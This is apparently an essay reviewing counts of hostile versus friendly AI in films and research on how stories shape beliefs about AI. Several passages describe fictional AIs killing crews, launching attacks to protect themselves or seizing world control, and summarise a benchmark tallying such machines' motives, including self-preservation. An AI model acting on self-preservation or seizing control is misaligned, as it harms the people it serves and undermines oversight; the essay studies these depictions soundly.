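Noessel scored each film or series on its attitude towards AI, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). *The Terminator* scores −2, while *Star Trek: The Next Generation* scores 2 for its likeable android, Data, despite his evil brother. The overall average is slightly below zero, though scores have risen slowly since *Metropolis* in 1927. Part of that rise comes from the very low starting point set by a couple of early films. On Sci-fi Interfaces, Noessel also warns that the survey probably favours productions in English.

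Kurpicz-Briki's *Threat, liberation and relationship* describes how Nadine Hammele's 2024 book on AI in film sorts Western feature films from the 1970s to the 2010s into three groups. In 29 films, AI threatens society or particular people. In 21, people want to imprison, reprogramme or destroy an AI, and it has to get free. The other 20 are about love, friendship or family ties between a person and an AI. If no film appears in more than one group, AI is the threat in about 41 per cent of them.

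Hammele's other two groups have plenty of conflict too. When an AI is trying to escape, the people are the aggressors. The romances and the parent-child relationships all fail after a while, and the friendships start with the human rejecting the machine. So every kind of story in the collection has conflict, as we would expect from premise 1, but the machine is the enemy in fewer than half. This is a problem for the usual version of the argument, in which a taste for conflict is the same as a taste for hostile AI.

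Hammele left out cyborgs and robots from other planets. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) were less strict in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, and their 113 films include *RoboCop*, the *Star Wars* series and a biopic of Alan Turing. They used software to sort passages from 565 pages of plot synopses into groups with similar vocabulary. The largest group, which they called "antagonist", contained 27 per cent of the passages the software could classify. A "support" group contained 22 per cent, and the rest covered topics such as the relationship between people and machines, or AI as part of a system of government.

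Those percentages measure how much of the text falls in each group, so long synopses count for more than short ones. The groups also depend heavily on a few franchises. Most of the antagonist group comes from the *Terminator* films, and its typical words include "door", "truck" and "pistol". The support group is mainly *Star Wars*, with typical words such as "rebel", "battle" and "falcon". The software sorted the text by its vocabulary, and the researchers then decided that the space battles showed AI helping humanity.

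A smaller study by Oliveira and Yadollahi covers 34 films and franchises with robots that interact socially with people. They found that the robots tended to be either extremely sociable or violent and destructive, with few in between. The sociable ones were slightly more common.

Jason Boyd's *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom* classifies 157 films by outcome, though parts of the article still describe an earlier set of 61. In 81 films, AI becomes dangerous and somebody stops it, and in 20 the machines win. The other 56 have no such catastrophe, although they may be bleak in other ways. AI poses a serious threat in 64 per cent of the films and defeats humanity in 13 per cent. Someone could quote either number as the rate at which films predict an AI disaster.

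### Why fictional machines misbehave

*SciFi-Benchmark*, a study from Google DeepMind and Princeton University (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), reports that the decisions of fictional AIs and robots agreed with human judgement only 21.2 per cent of the time.

Researchers wanted to find out whether modern language models would behave better than fictional robots. They asked a language model to list works in which an AI or robot makes an ethical or unethical decision, recall each decision, and suggest alternatives. The model worked from memory, without the books or scripts. This produced more than 9,000 questions from 824 works, 95 of which were scientific books. HAL's question, for example, is what to do about the astronaut who wants to re-enter the ship, and one alternative to HAL's choice is to open the airlock and explain everything.

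The 21.2 per cent figure is based on very little of this material. Three people labelled the answers to only 51 questions, from six works: *2001*, *R.U.R.*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E*, Asimov's story "Runaround" and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a work of philosophy. The main results use only the 189 answers on which all three agreed. Those answers include the alternatives as well as the machines' own decisions, so the decisions probably number fifty at most. Replacing *WALL-E* with another film about a killer robot would change the result noticeably.

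Bad decisions are not always hostile ones, either. Bostrom's paperclip maker counts as misbehaving, although it bears nobody any ill will.

Sermanet and colleagues also had a language model explain the machines' problematic decisions, using about 13,000 moments from 783 works. This much broader analysis produced more surprising results. The most common reasons were misinterpreting instructions (14.8 per cent), "utilitarian calculation" (14.6), conflicting goals (11.9) and poor assessment of risk (11.3). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1 per cent and strategic advantage for 0.3. Misread instructions and conflicting goals were together about five times as common as these two self-interested reasons combined, and neither hatred nor revenge was among the ten most common reasons.

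If this is right, fiction contains far more indifferent, or at least misguided, AI than its reputation suggests. HAL kills the crew because of the mission's secret objective, and Colossus takes over the world to keep the peace. Someone who remembers these as stories about evil computers has forgotten the computers' motives.

The table may undercount self-preservation, however, because the language model got Skynet's motive wrong in *The Terminator*, one of the best-known plots in science fiction. In the model's account, Skynet launches its nuclear attack as the logical way to preserve the planet. In the film, it attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge the error and argue that such errors don't matter for a set of ethical puzzles, which is reasonable, but they matter a great deal to anyone who uses the table to measure how common each motive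 is. If the model often replaced selfish motives with high-minded ones, self-preservation is more common than 5.1 per cent.

The researchers also draw a conclusion about real AI. With a suitable list of rules, the model they tested agreed with the labellers 95.8 per cent of the time, and they take the contrast with fiction as a sign that misread instructions are not a realistic danger in modern systems. But the model was judging which actions were acceptable, while the fictional machines were acting, and a system that can recognise a wrong action may still take it.

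### Why the figures differ

*Terminator 2* shows how one film can support almost any of these figures, depending on how it is classified. One killer machine hunts a boy, and an older model protects him. Labelling the film's AI as either friend or foe means ignoring one of these main characters. Someone who counts decisions will find good and bad ones on both sides, while someone who classifies films by their endings would probably put it among those in which people avert the threat. If software sorts the synopsis by vocabulary, words about guns and trucks will push it towards classing the AI as an antagonist, despite the older machine's protective role.

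| Count | What it measures | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stat Significant | AI characters as friend or foe | AI films among 24,000 Wikipedia summaries | About half are villains |
| Sci-fi Interfaces | Attitude to AI, from −2 to 2 | Films and television since 1927 | Slightly below 0 |
| Hammele, as reported by Kurpicz-Briki | Main type of story | Western films, 1970s to 2010s | 29 threat, 21 liberation, 20 relationship |
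| Peiro and colleagues | Passages of plot synopsis | 113 films | 27% antagonist, 22% support |
| Oliveira and Yadollahi | Traits of social robots | 34 films and franchises | Sociable slightly ahead of violent |
| Boyd | How the story ends | 157 films | 81 threats averted, 56 without doom, 20 full doom |
| Sermanet and colleagues | Individual decisions | Six well-known works | 21.2% match human judgement |

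Fame probably explains some of the differences too. In *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, Valdivia Alonso (2026) chose nine films from those with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb, and linked the well-known live-action dystopias with pessimism about technology. Choosing films this way is sensible for studying what most people have seen, but it is a bad way to find out what writers produce because it leaves out films that didn't interest audiences.

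If AI is hostile more often in famous films than in obscure ones, that would be direct evidence that audiences select for hostility. AI does seem more hostile in the six well-known works in *SciFi-Benchmark* than in the thousands of films on Wikipedia, but the two studies measured different things. Stat Significant could answer the question fairly easily, because it has already labelled the villains and ranked AI films by how often other Wikipedia pages link to them. It doesn't report whether villains are more common near the top of the ranking.

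### What an unskewed set of stories would look like

It is hard to say what share of fictional AIs we should expect to be villains, though half seems high. To measure directly how much writers and studios favor hostile AI, researchers would need the plots that writers abandoned and studios turned down, which Wikipedia doesn't cover.

A comparison with human characters in the same films would be more practical. If half of the important human characters were villains too, filmmakers would be treating machines much like people, and the bias would be towards conflict in general. If only a fifth of the humans were villains, premise 2 would look much stronger. None of the counts includes this comparison, although researchers could make it with the same summaries and much the same software.

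Comparing fiction with real AI is harder, because the argument about AI's motives mostly concerns much more capable future systems, which can't yet be compared with the films. Films don't reflect current AI either, most of which does narrow tasks such as filtering spam or recommending songs. Noessel points out that such systems rarely get into a story because explaining them takes more time than they are worth to the plot.

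Another problem with comparing the share of films that have hostile AI to the chance that advanced AI will be hostile is that the share is a frequency across many stories, while the chance is a probability about one future. Even if every screenwriter knew that the chance was 10 per cent, they would have no reason to put a hostile machine in one film in ten. They might make no such films because everyone was tired of the subject, or many because a 10 per cent chance of disaster is frightening.

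So these counts can't show that fiction exaggerates the danger. The lack of change in Stat Significant's figure is better evidence that filmmakers aren't following the facts. In seventy years, computers have gone from filling a room and doing arithmetic to holding conversations with people on their phones. If what engineers learned about AI had much influence on whether screenwriters made it a villain, we would expect the proportion to have changed at some point. It could have stayed the same because we learned nothing in that time about the motives of advanced AI, but a stable demand for villains is a simpler explanation.

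### Bodies, lone machines and human victories

Fiction also favours robots and human-like AI, although most people who use AI today do so through a screen. Sci-fi Interfaces found robots in about 84 per cent of the films and series it surveyed, AI without a robot body in 42 per cent, and both in some. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Wright, 2022) summarises research by Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues that divides fictional AI into four types: rigid machines that don't learn, AI that assists a particular person, AI that runs infrastructure, and AI that looks and talks like a human being. The last type is the most common, and usually serves as a metaphor for a human being.

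An AI character that serves as a metaphor for a human being needs human motives. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong told Empire magazine that films get AI wrong because they "are actually made by humans, for humans". Films need to give actors human emotions to play, which favours hostile and loving machines equally over indifferent ones. This could be why Oliveira and Yadollahi found so many robots at the two extremes.

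Many of the best-known stories also concern a single powerful AI. HAL is the only AI on its spaceship, Skynet controls the defence network, and the Entity in the recent *Mission: Impossible* films is the one AI that every government wants. *Colossus* starts with an American computer and a Soviet one, but they soon act as one. A lone enemy is easier to follow than thousands of systems with different owners and different faults. The bias towards a single AI is only an impression from famous examples, however, since none of the counts recorded how many AIs each story had.

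The human victories in Boyd's data are better documented. Once AI becomes a threat, people stop it in 81 of 101 films. Bostrom's complaint about robot wars was that films favour disasters that a hero can prevent, and a success rate of 80 per cent is consistent with that. The weaknesses that writers give their superintelligences help to explain this rate, because they let a character stop the AI before the film ends. Even if these plots make audiences overestimate the chance of facing a hostile AI, the endings could make them too optimistic about surviving it.

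Human victory over the machines may be becoming less common in films. Senses of Cinema's *AI at the Movies and the Second Coming* argues that bleak endings now often replace the traditional happy one, citing *Alien: Covenant* (2017), in which the android David defeats Daniels, the last human left to oppose him. Boyd's totals combine films from the whole history of cinema, so they can't show whether machines now win more often.

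## How stories change what people believe

Film counts measure what studios offer, but premise 3 depends on what audiences take from the films. Most research on this used stories about illness, crime or prejudice, and only a few studies used stories about robots ("Whether AI fiction makes people expect hostile AI"). Psychologists have proposed several ways a story might change a belief. Some could lead a viewer to think that advanced AI will be hostile, while others would only make killer robots come to mind more quickly.

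### How much a story changes beliefs on average

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pools earlier studies of narrative persuasion. It reports the results as correlations, where zero means that the story made no difference.

| What the story might change | Studies | Participants | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
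| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | 0.17 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | 0.17 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 978 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a shift of roughly a third of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 63rd percentile. Whether the story was fictional had no clear effect on the results.

A newer and larger analysis, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), found very similar results. It covered 77 experimental comparisons using film, television and radio, with more than 24,000 participants. Stories moved beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations compared with no message or an unrelated one. Across all outcomes, films and programmes made purely to entertain had about as much effect as those made to persuade (0.24 and 0.23), so a film can change what people think of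 AI even if its director isn't campaigning against it.

The effect was much larger in laboratories (0.32) than in field experiments (0.11), and the field estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. Someone who watches *The Terminator* at home, partly distracted by a phone, is more like the participants in the field experiments than those in the laboratory.

Stories also don't seem to be much better than other messages at changing beliefs. Rahmani and colleagues found a difference of 0.008 standard deviations in beliefs between stories and non-narrative messages containing the same information, though they found few studies that made this comparison. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) found that stories had an advantage for attitudes and intentions but almost none for beliefs (0.02). *Impact of narratives on persuasion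 in health communication* pooled 25 studies and found that stories had a small effect in audio and video but no significant effect in print. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude* found that statistics change beliefs more than stories do.

A dull article claiming that machines will turn on us might therefore persuade its readers about as well as a film would, but hardly anybody would read it. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract larger and more varied audiences, although none of their experiments tested this by letting people choose between a story and a plainer version. If they are right, narrative appeal affects beliefs mainly by determining which claims people hear.

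### Absorption in a story

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, which psychologists think makes people less inclined to argue with what the story says. Green and Brock developed a questionnaire to measure transportation in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), with items about whether readers could picture the events and whether their minds wandered.

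In the first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. For some students the text looked like a newspaper report, and for others like a short story from a fiction magazine. They then answered questions such as how often somebody is stabbed to death in an Ohio mall, with options from once every 50 years to once a week. The more absorbed half of the readers thought such violence was more common, scoring 11.35 on an index of two questions, compared with 10.26 for the other half. They were also somewhat more in favor of restricting psychiatric patients' freedom.

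Students who thought they were reading fiction were just as absorbed as those who thought they were reading fact, and their beliefs were no less consistent with the story. About a third of them couldn't correctly say afterwards whether it was fact or fiction, but the results were similar among those who could. However, the text was adapted from a doctor's account of a real killing, so it may have been more believable than a film about a robot war.

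In a second experiment, Green and Brock asked readers to circle anything in the story that rang false. Absorbed readers circled about four passages on average, while less absorbed readers circled more than ten. This fits the idea that absorption suppresses criticism, but the same difference would appear if finding the story implausible kept people from becoming absorbed.

To find out whether absorption changes beliefs or beliefs change absorption, researchers have to control how absorbed people are, which proved difficult. Green and Brock told some readers to look for words too hard for a ten-year-old, but several reported getting caught up in the story anyway. Instructions made no reliable difference to absorption in two experiments. In a fourth experiment, with 258 students and a story about a boy and his dog stranded on the ice, stronger instructions did reduce absorption, and readers'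 beliefs were then less consistent with the story. This is much better evidence that absorption changes beliefs than the earlier correlations.

The link between absorption and belief has held up well across many topics, according to a meta-analysis of 76 articles cited by Green and Appel (2024) in *Narrative Transportation*. Absorption explains less well why stories sometimes persuade better than other messages. Oschatz and Marker estimated that it contributed only 0.01 to the advantage immediately after exposure, compared with 0.13 from everything else, and they couldn't detect any contribution after a delay.

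Being absorbed in a story could change what people believe about an AI's motives, because a viewer caught up in *The Terminator* may not ask why a defence computer would care whether it survived. Someone absorbed in *WALL-E* may likewise not ask why a rubbish-compacting robot would fall in love, so absorption would make people more likely to expect hostile AI only if the more absorbing stories are about hostile machines.

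### Learning false facts from fiction

People also pick up incidental information from stories, even when it is wrong. In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), Marsh, Meade and Roediger had students read short stories in which characters made claims about the world, some true and some false. On a later general-knowledge test, students were more likely to give a false answer if they had read it in a story. They often knew that an answer had appeared in a story, but reading it also made them more likely to think they had known it before the experiment.

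Warning readers about errors doesn't stop them from learning false facts from stories. Green and Appel describe a later experiment by Marsh and Fazio in which a character says that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. The researchers warned readers that the stories might contain mistakes, but readers still repeated errors like this one on the test. The story format doesn't seem to be responsible, though. In research by Fazio and colleagues, absorption in the story made no difference to how many errors people learned, and people learned more errors from a list than from a story.

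Gerrig and Prentice found in 1991 that readers are more likely to adopt general claims from a story than details of its setting. A political drama, for instance, may change viewers' minds about an issue without convincing them that the fictional president is in office. Similarly, viewers don't leave *The Terminator* believing that Skynet exists, but some might leave believing that any machine that becomes self-aware will fight to stay switched on. Few viewers know enough about AI to contradict this general claim about motives.

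Green and Appel also describe an experiment that bears more directly on selection effects. Strange and Leung gave people a story about a student who drops out of high school, and told some of them that the case was not typical. The story still influenced what these readers thought causes students to drop out. Telling filmgoers that studios choose plots for their drama may therefore help less than one would hope.

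### Persuasion that grows with delay

If people remember a claim but forget that it came from a novel, they might believe it more over time. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect. Appel and Richter tested it in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007). Their 81 participants read either a story containing true and false claims about the world or an unrelated story. The false claims had a large effect on beliefs immediately after reading and a larger effect in a group tested two weeks later. Readers tested immediately were less certain of their beliefs than normal, but certainty was back to normal in the group tested later.

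That study is small, and its main result has not generalized well. *Our House of Cards*, a paper on political fiction, cites a 2011 study by Jensen and colleagues as further evidence that effects can grow. But Rahmani and colleagues report that almost all the studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects found a decline. Across all the studies they collected, the average effect was 0.27 standard deviations immediately after the story and 0.20 more than a day later.

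Oschatz and Marker asked instead whether stories keep their advantage over other messages. They found no sign that the advantage grew or disappeared over periods of up to 180 days. This doesn't show whether the effects themselves lasted, because the effects of both kinds of message could have faded at the same rate.

For the argument about AI to hold, a film's effect has to last until the viewer next thinks about the subject or sees another film like it, but it doesn't have to grow. The evidence that such effects last is reasonably good, at least over a few weeks.

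### Years of watching television

All of these experiments used one story or a handful, while people who worry about the influence of science fiction are usually thinking of decades of exposure. Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to a recurring media picture shifts people's beliefs about the world towards that picture. The communication scholar George Gerbner developed it in the 1970s by comparing heavy and light television viewers. He asked them, for example, how likely they were to be involved in violence in a given week. Heavy viewers tended to choose the higher of two figures, which was closer to the level of violence on television than to crime statistics.

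Gerbner's evidence came from surveys, so it could not show that television was the cause. Frightened people may stay home and watch more of it, and people who are poor or out of work may both watch more and live in more dangerous places. In 1980 the sociologists Paul Hirsch and Michael Hughes separately reanalysed the data and found that much of the relationship disappeared when they controlled for several such differences at once.

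Later studies have still found a small relationship. A 2021 meta-analysis by Hermann and colleagues, which covered five decades of research and about 400 samples, put the average correlation at about 0.1. Differences in viewing would then account for about 1 per cent of the variation in beliefs. A relationship that small can matter for something that reaches nearly everyone, but knowing how much two people watch would barely help you predict which of them is more afraid of crime. Cultivation research compares heavy viewers with light ones, so it also has trouble detecting the effect of a message that reaches everybody. If even light viewers have seen plenty of evil robots, the comparison will underestimate the effect.

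Cultivation could also make people more optimistic. According to Green and Appel, a 2008 study by Appel found that people who watched more non-fiction television tended to believe more strongly that the world is dangerous, as Gerbner would have predicted. People who watched more crime dramas and other entertainment tended to believe more strongly that the world is just, presumably because the detective usually catches the murderer. Humans often win in AI films, which could encourage a similar optimism.

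The psychologist L. J. Shrum found that cultivation effects are more likely when people answer by rule of thumb than when researchers encourage them to think carefully. That would make sense if television mostly supplies examples that come to mind easily and doesn't change what people conclude when they think carefully.

### What is easy to imagine

Availability is the tendency to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group became more likely to predict the result it had imagined.

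Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found the same for personal events such as being arrested or winning a contest. They also went door to door, giving some people information about cable television and asking others to imagine having it. When the cable company later offered subscriptions, about 47 per cent of those who had imagined having cable signed up, compared with 20 per cent of those who had only heard the information.

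Imagining an event can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to imagine. In 1985 Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who also imagined catching it thought they were more likely to get it if the symptoms were easy to picture, and less likely if they were hard to picture.

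This could be a serious problem for anyone trying to explain indifferent AI. Most people can picture a metal skeleton with a gun because they have seen one in films. A machine that takes the sun's energy for its own purposes and lets the Earth freeze is much harder to picture, and people asked to imagine it might come away thinking it less likely than before. This is speculative, since the experiment was about livers rather than AI, but it suggests that availability could make hostile AI seem more likely than indifferent AI, even to people who have heard the arguments for both.

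It is also unclear what people have to imagine for their beliefs to change. Levi and Pryor found that thinking of reasons why a candidate would win a 1984 presidential debate changed people's predictions, but picturing the victory did not. If that is generally true, a poster of a killer robot should have little effect on what people expect, while a film that explains why the robot started killing could have more.

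### Details that make a story seem likelier

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. The pair can't be more probable, because whenever both happen, each one happens. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, and was deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second. Linda doesn't sound like a bank teller, and the detail about feminism makes the second answer fit her description better.

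Critics have objected that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make the other answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman anticipated this and tried a version that said "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. The error became less common, but 57 per cent of people still made it. Asking about numbers of people instead of probabilities reduced the error more. In a question about heart attacks, the error rate fell from 65 to 25 per cent when people estimated how many men out of 100 fitted each description.

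A different experiment in the same paper avoids the objection and is more relevant to forecasting. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a conference of professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. Each forecaster saw only one question, so the contrast between the two can't have misled them. The invasion gave them a reason for the suspension they had not thought of.

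A screenplay consists largely of reasons why one event leads to the next. Suppose a plot about an AI takeover has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The whole sequence has only a 33 per cent chance of happening, but each step makes the next more believable, so a viewer may find the fifth step more convincing than if someone had asserted it without the story.

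A motive is one of these added details. "An AI kills thousands of people" must be at least as probable as "an AI comes to resent its makers and kills thousands of people", but the second can seem more likely because it includes a reason for the killing. Resentment is also easier to understand than the side effects of an unfamiliar goal, so the fallacy may favour stories about hostile AI in particular. Tversky and Kahneman did not test anything like this. An equally detailed story about a grateful AI that cures cancer should also seem more likely for the same reason.

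### Which mechanisms could change beliefs about motives

Absorption in a story and the learning of general claims from it are the most likely to change what a person believes about AI's motives. In both cases, she accepts a claim about how machines behave, such as that intelligence brings a desire for power. She could then apply that claim to an AI that no film has shown, and it would still affect her conclusions after she had forgotten the film that gave her the idea.

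Availability need not involve any such belief. A man who has just seen *The Terminator* might put the chance of hostile AI at 20 per cent because the robots are fresh in his mind, then at 5 per cent a month later, without changing his view of what machines want. The conjunction fallacy can also disappear when someone asks the question differently. Shrum's results suggest that availability explains much of cultivation. If so, a survey that asks for quick answers about AI will make fiction look more influential than one that gives people time to think.

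This distinction is less clear in practice. People rarely estimate carefully how likely AI is to be hostile, and a voter or a minister may act on the first answer that comes to mind. With enough repetition, they may also come to sincerely believe it.

Stories can also change what people find acceptable without changing what they expect. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on dystopian fiction, a genre that includes *The Hunger Games*. The stories consistently made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, they did not reduce people's trust in government or their sense that they could influence politics.

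The equivalent for AI would be a film about a murderous machine that makes viewers more willing to approve of shutting down or destroying AI systems, but no more likely to expect real ones to be murderous. However, people can compare a fictional government with a lifetime's experience of real ones, while nobody has any experience of superintelligence. Fiction may therefore influence their expectations of AI more than it influenced their trust in government.

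## Whether AI fiction makes people expect hostile AI

Few researchers have tested premise 3 with stories about AI or robots. They mostly asked whether people support AI research, oppose autonomous weapons or would let a robot look after them in old age. People can oppose AI for reasons unrelated to its motives, such as a fear of losing their jobs, so these answers don't measure what people expect AI to want. On the whole, the studies suggest that fiction strongly influences what people picture when they think about AI's future but has only a weak effect on what they think will happen.

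### The label "killer robots"

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and people who favour developing them accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested that accusation in a 2018 paper, which they summarised on the politics site Good Authority.

Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they would have the films in mind, and half answered it afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's views. Neither the label nor the reminder of the films made a significant difference to the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey,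 Carpenter had found that the label didn't change support for a ban campaign either, and concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are frightening.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Among the most devoted fans, opposition was stronger still if the questions about films came first. The link between watching and opposing is only a correlation, since people choose their own films and those who already distrust machines may enjoy seeing them go wrong. The effect of question order is better evidence of cause, because the researchers decided who got the film questions first. But it is also more likely to be a fluke, because it appeared in one small group and not in the whole sample. If it is real, it looks like an availability effect, in which the questions bring films to mind and change people's answers for a while.

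People can oppose autonomous weapons without having any view on whether AI would be hostile, because these weapons kill people only when their owners build them to. When Young and Carpenter asked people for their reasons, they gave moral, philosophical and tactical ones, and only a few mentioned science fiction.

Frightening pictures may have more effect when an argument comes with them. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment that paired images of AI with text about it. The images showed either menacing machines such as Skynet or friendly robots, and the text presented AI as either a source of progress or a Pandora's box. Support for AI was lowest among people who got the menacing image with the Pandora's box text, and highest among those who got the friendly robot with the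 text about progress. The researchers measured support for AI, so a person could have scored low without thinking that real machines resemble Skynet.

### What science-fiction viewers think of AI

Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again about six months later. Questioning the same people twice made it easier to tell cause from effect, because the researchers could check whether those who watched more science fiction in March had changed their minds about AI by the autumn, after allowing for their initial views.

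On average, watching science fiction predicted neither support for AI in March nor any later change in that support. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the effects of friendly machines in science fiction may have cancelled out those of hostile ones.

Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with following technology news and talking about technology. Among people who regularly followed technology news, predicted support on a scale from 0 to 4 was 2.30 for those who never watched science fiction and 2.89 for those who watched it regularly. Among people who never followed such news, the figures were 2.33 and 2.40. By contrast, regular science-fiction viewers who often talked about technology with friends and family scored lower (1.77) than those who never did (2.65).

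The researchers' explanation is that news coverage of AI was fairly favourable at the time. In a sample of 114 stories, 55 per cent presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a Pandora's box, so viewers who followed the news may have found friendly machines more believable and hostile ones less so. Conversation may have had the opposite effect because menacing machines are more fun to talk about. That would fit the retelling experiments, in which people tended to keep bad events and threats. But all the combinations together accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's later attitudes, and Brewer and colleagues warn against overinterpreting them.

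They also asked what first came to mind when people thought about AI. About 13 per cent mentioned some danger, 9 per cent some benefit, and 11 per cent science fiction. Only 56 people, or 3 per cent, mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. Regular viewers of science fiction were more likely than others to mention a film, but no more likely to mention a danger. This question tests premise 3 more directly than the questions about support do, and the answers count against the premise, though not conclusively. Many people answered in a word or two, and someone who wrote only "Terminator" may have been thinking of a robot uprising or just of a robot.

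### A friendly robot on film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested the effect of a whole film by randomly assigning 56 students to watch one of two. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends his care robot. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. The students found the two films equally absorbing.

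Students who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what care robots might do, by a full point on a five-point scale. They were only 0.16 of a point more willing to use one, which was not a significant difference, and the gap was about the same two weeks later. With so few students, the true effect on willingness could be anything from a drop of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

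The paper nevertheless concludes that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of new technology, and bases this on three linked findings. The film gave students a clearer idea of care robots, students with a clearer idea felt that such robots fitted their own values better, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. The experiment tested only the first link. The other two are correlations, and a student who already liked the idea of robots might well have given higher scores on all three measures. As a possible explanation for the film's lack of overall effect, Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a care robot can also put people off.

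A film about a murderous AI might have a larger effect than one about a kind robot. The researchers didn't test a story about dangerous technology, but they acknowledge that one might produce more negative results. The most direct test of premise 3 would be to show *The Terminator* to one group and an unrelated thriller to another, then ask both groups some weeks later what an AI more capable than people would probably try to do.

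Viewers may also be more careful with science fiction than with other stories. According to Appel and colleagues, Rapp and others found in 2014 that people use information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but rely on it less than on information from stories with ordinary settings. Most of the general research on how stories change beliefs used stories with ordinary settings, such as a shopping mall, so it may overstate how much films about AI change beliefs. But few viewers know enough about AI to reject a film's portrayal of it.

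### The imagination gap

The most detailed evidence comes from *Envisioning AI futures*, for which Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They excluded anyone studying science or engineering or working in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

The interviewers asked each student to imagine a bad and a good future involving AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. Most surveys don't separate the futures people imagine from the ones they expect.

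Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. About a third used a film's title in place of a description, and one answered the question about a bad future with just "Like the Matrix!" Their bad futures included robot uprisings, dictatorships run by machines and people with nothing left to do. They described good futures more briefly and vaguely, mentioning better healthcare or robots that do the washing-up. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some of those who found the good one easier said it was because they wanted it to happen, which Vicsek and Pinter suspect was wishful thinking.

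Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". People can describe bad AI futures in more detail than good ones, which the researchers attribute to films having given them a plot for the bad ones, with turning points and roles. The students could name very few positive examples from science fiction. Some instead cited the early scenes of dark films, before anything goes wrong.

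A future in which everything works gives both interviewees and screenwriters little to say, so a shortage of cheerful films may not fully explain why the students described bad futures in much more detail than good ones. Asking the same students about a technology that rarely appears in films, such as new kinds of fertiliser, would test this. If their bad futures were again much more detailed, science fiction would not be the main cause.

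The students mostly didn't expect the futures they described so well. They thought films exaggerated, and they tended to place anything like a machine takeover 100 or 200 years away, though they considered helpful household robots quite achievable. But only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic. Two called it highly realistic, and nearly all the others thought it contained some truth. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that films partly and indirectly influenced what the students expected, and that students often rejected a film's plot but thought a milder version of its problem could be real.

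The researchers didn't sort the interview answers by what the milder version was, though this would be useful to know. A student who drops the robots' hatred of people but keeps the loss of control has moved from expecting hostile AI towards expecting indifferent AI, while a student who imagines the same hatred with less destruction still expects hostile AI.

A few students found the films' portrayal of AI so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about AI themselves, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. Advice to correct for the influence of fiction could lead such people to correct for it twice. Someone who has already lowered her estimate of the danger because films annoyed her might lower it again after reading that films bias people.

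Surveys that compare science-fiction fans with other people may miss some of the genre's influence, because it can also affect people who aren't fans. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," said one student. Others had picked up the idea of an AI takeover from jokes on the internet. Cultivation research has the same problem with messages that reach nearly everyone. Eight students said that science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it. They could still be right, since a person can use a film to illustrate an opinion she got elsewhere, but this is a reason not to rely on people's own accounts of where their opinions came from.

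One student estimated that "four out of five robot films are about them taking control over us", but in the largest count of films, AI was a villain about half the time. She may have seen an unusual selection, or remembered the hostile robots better than the others.

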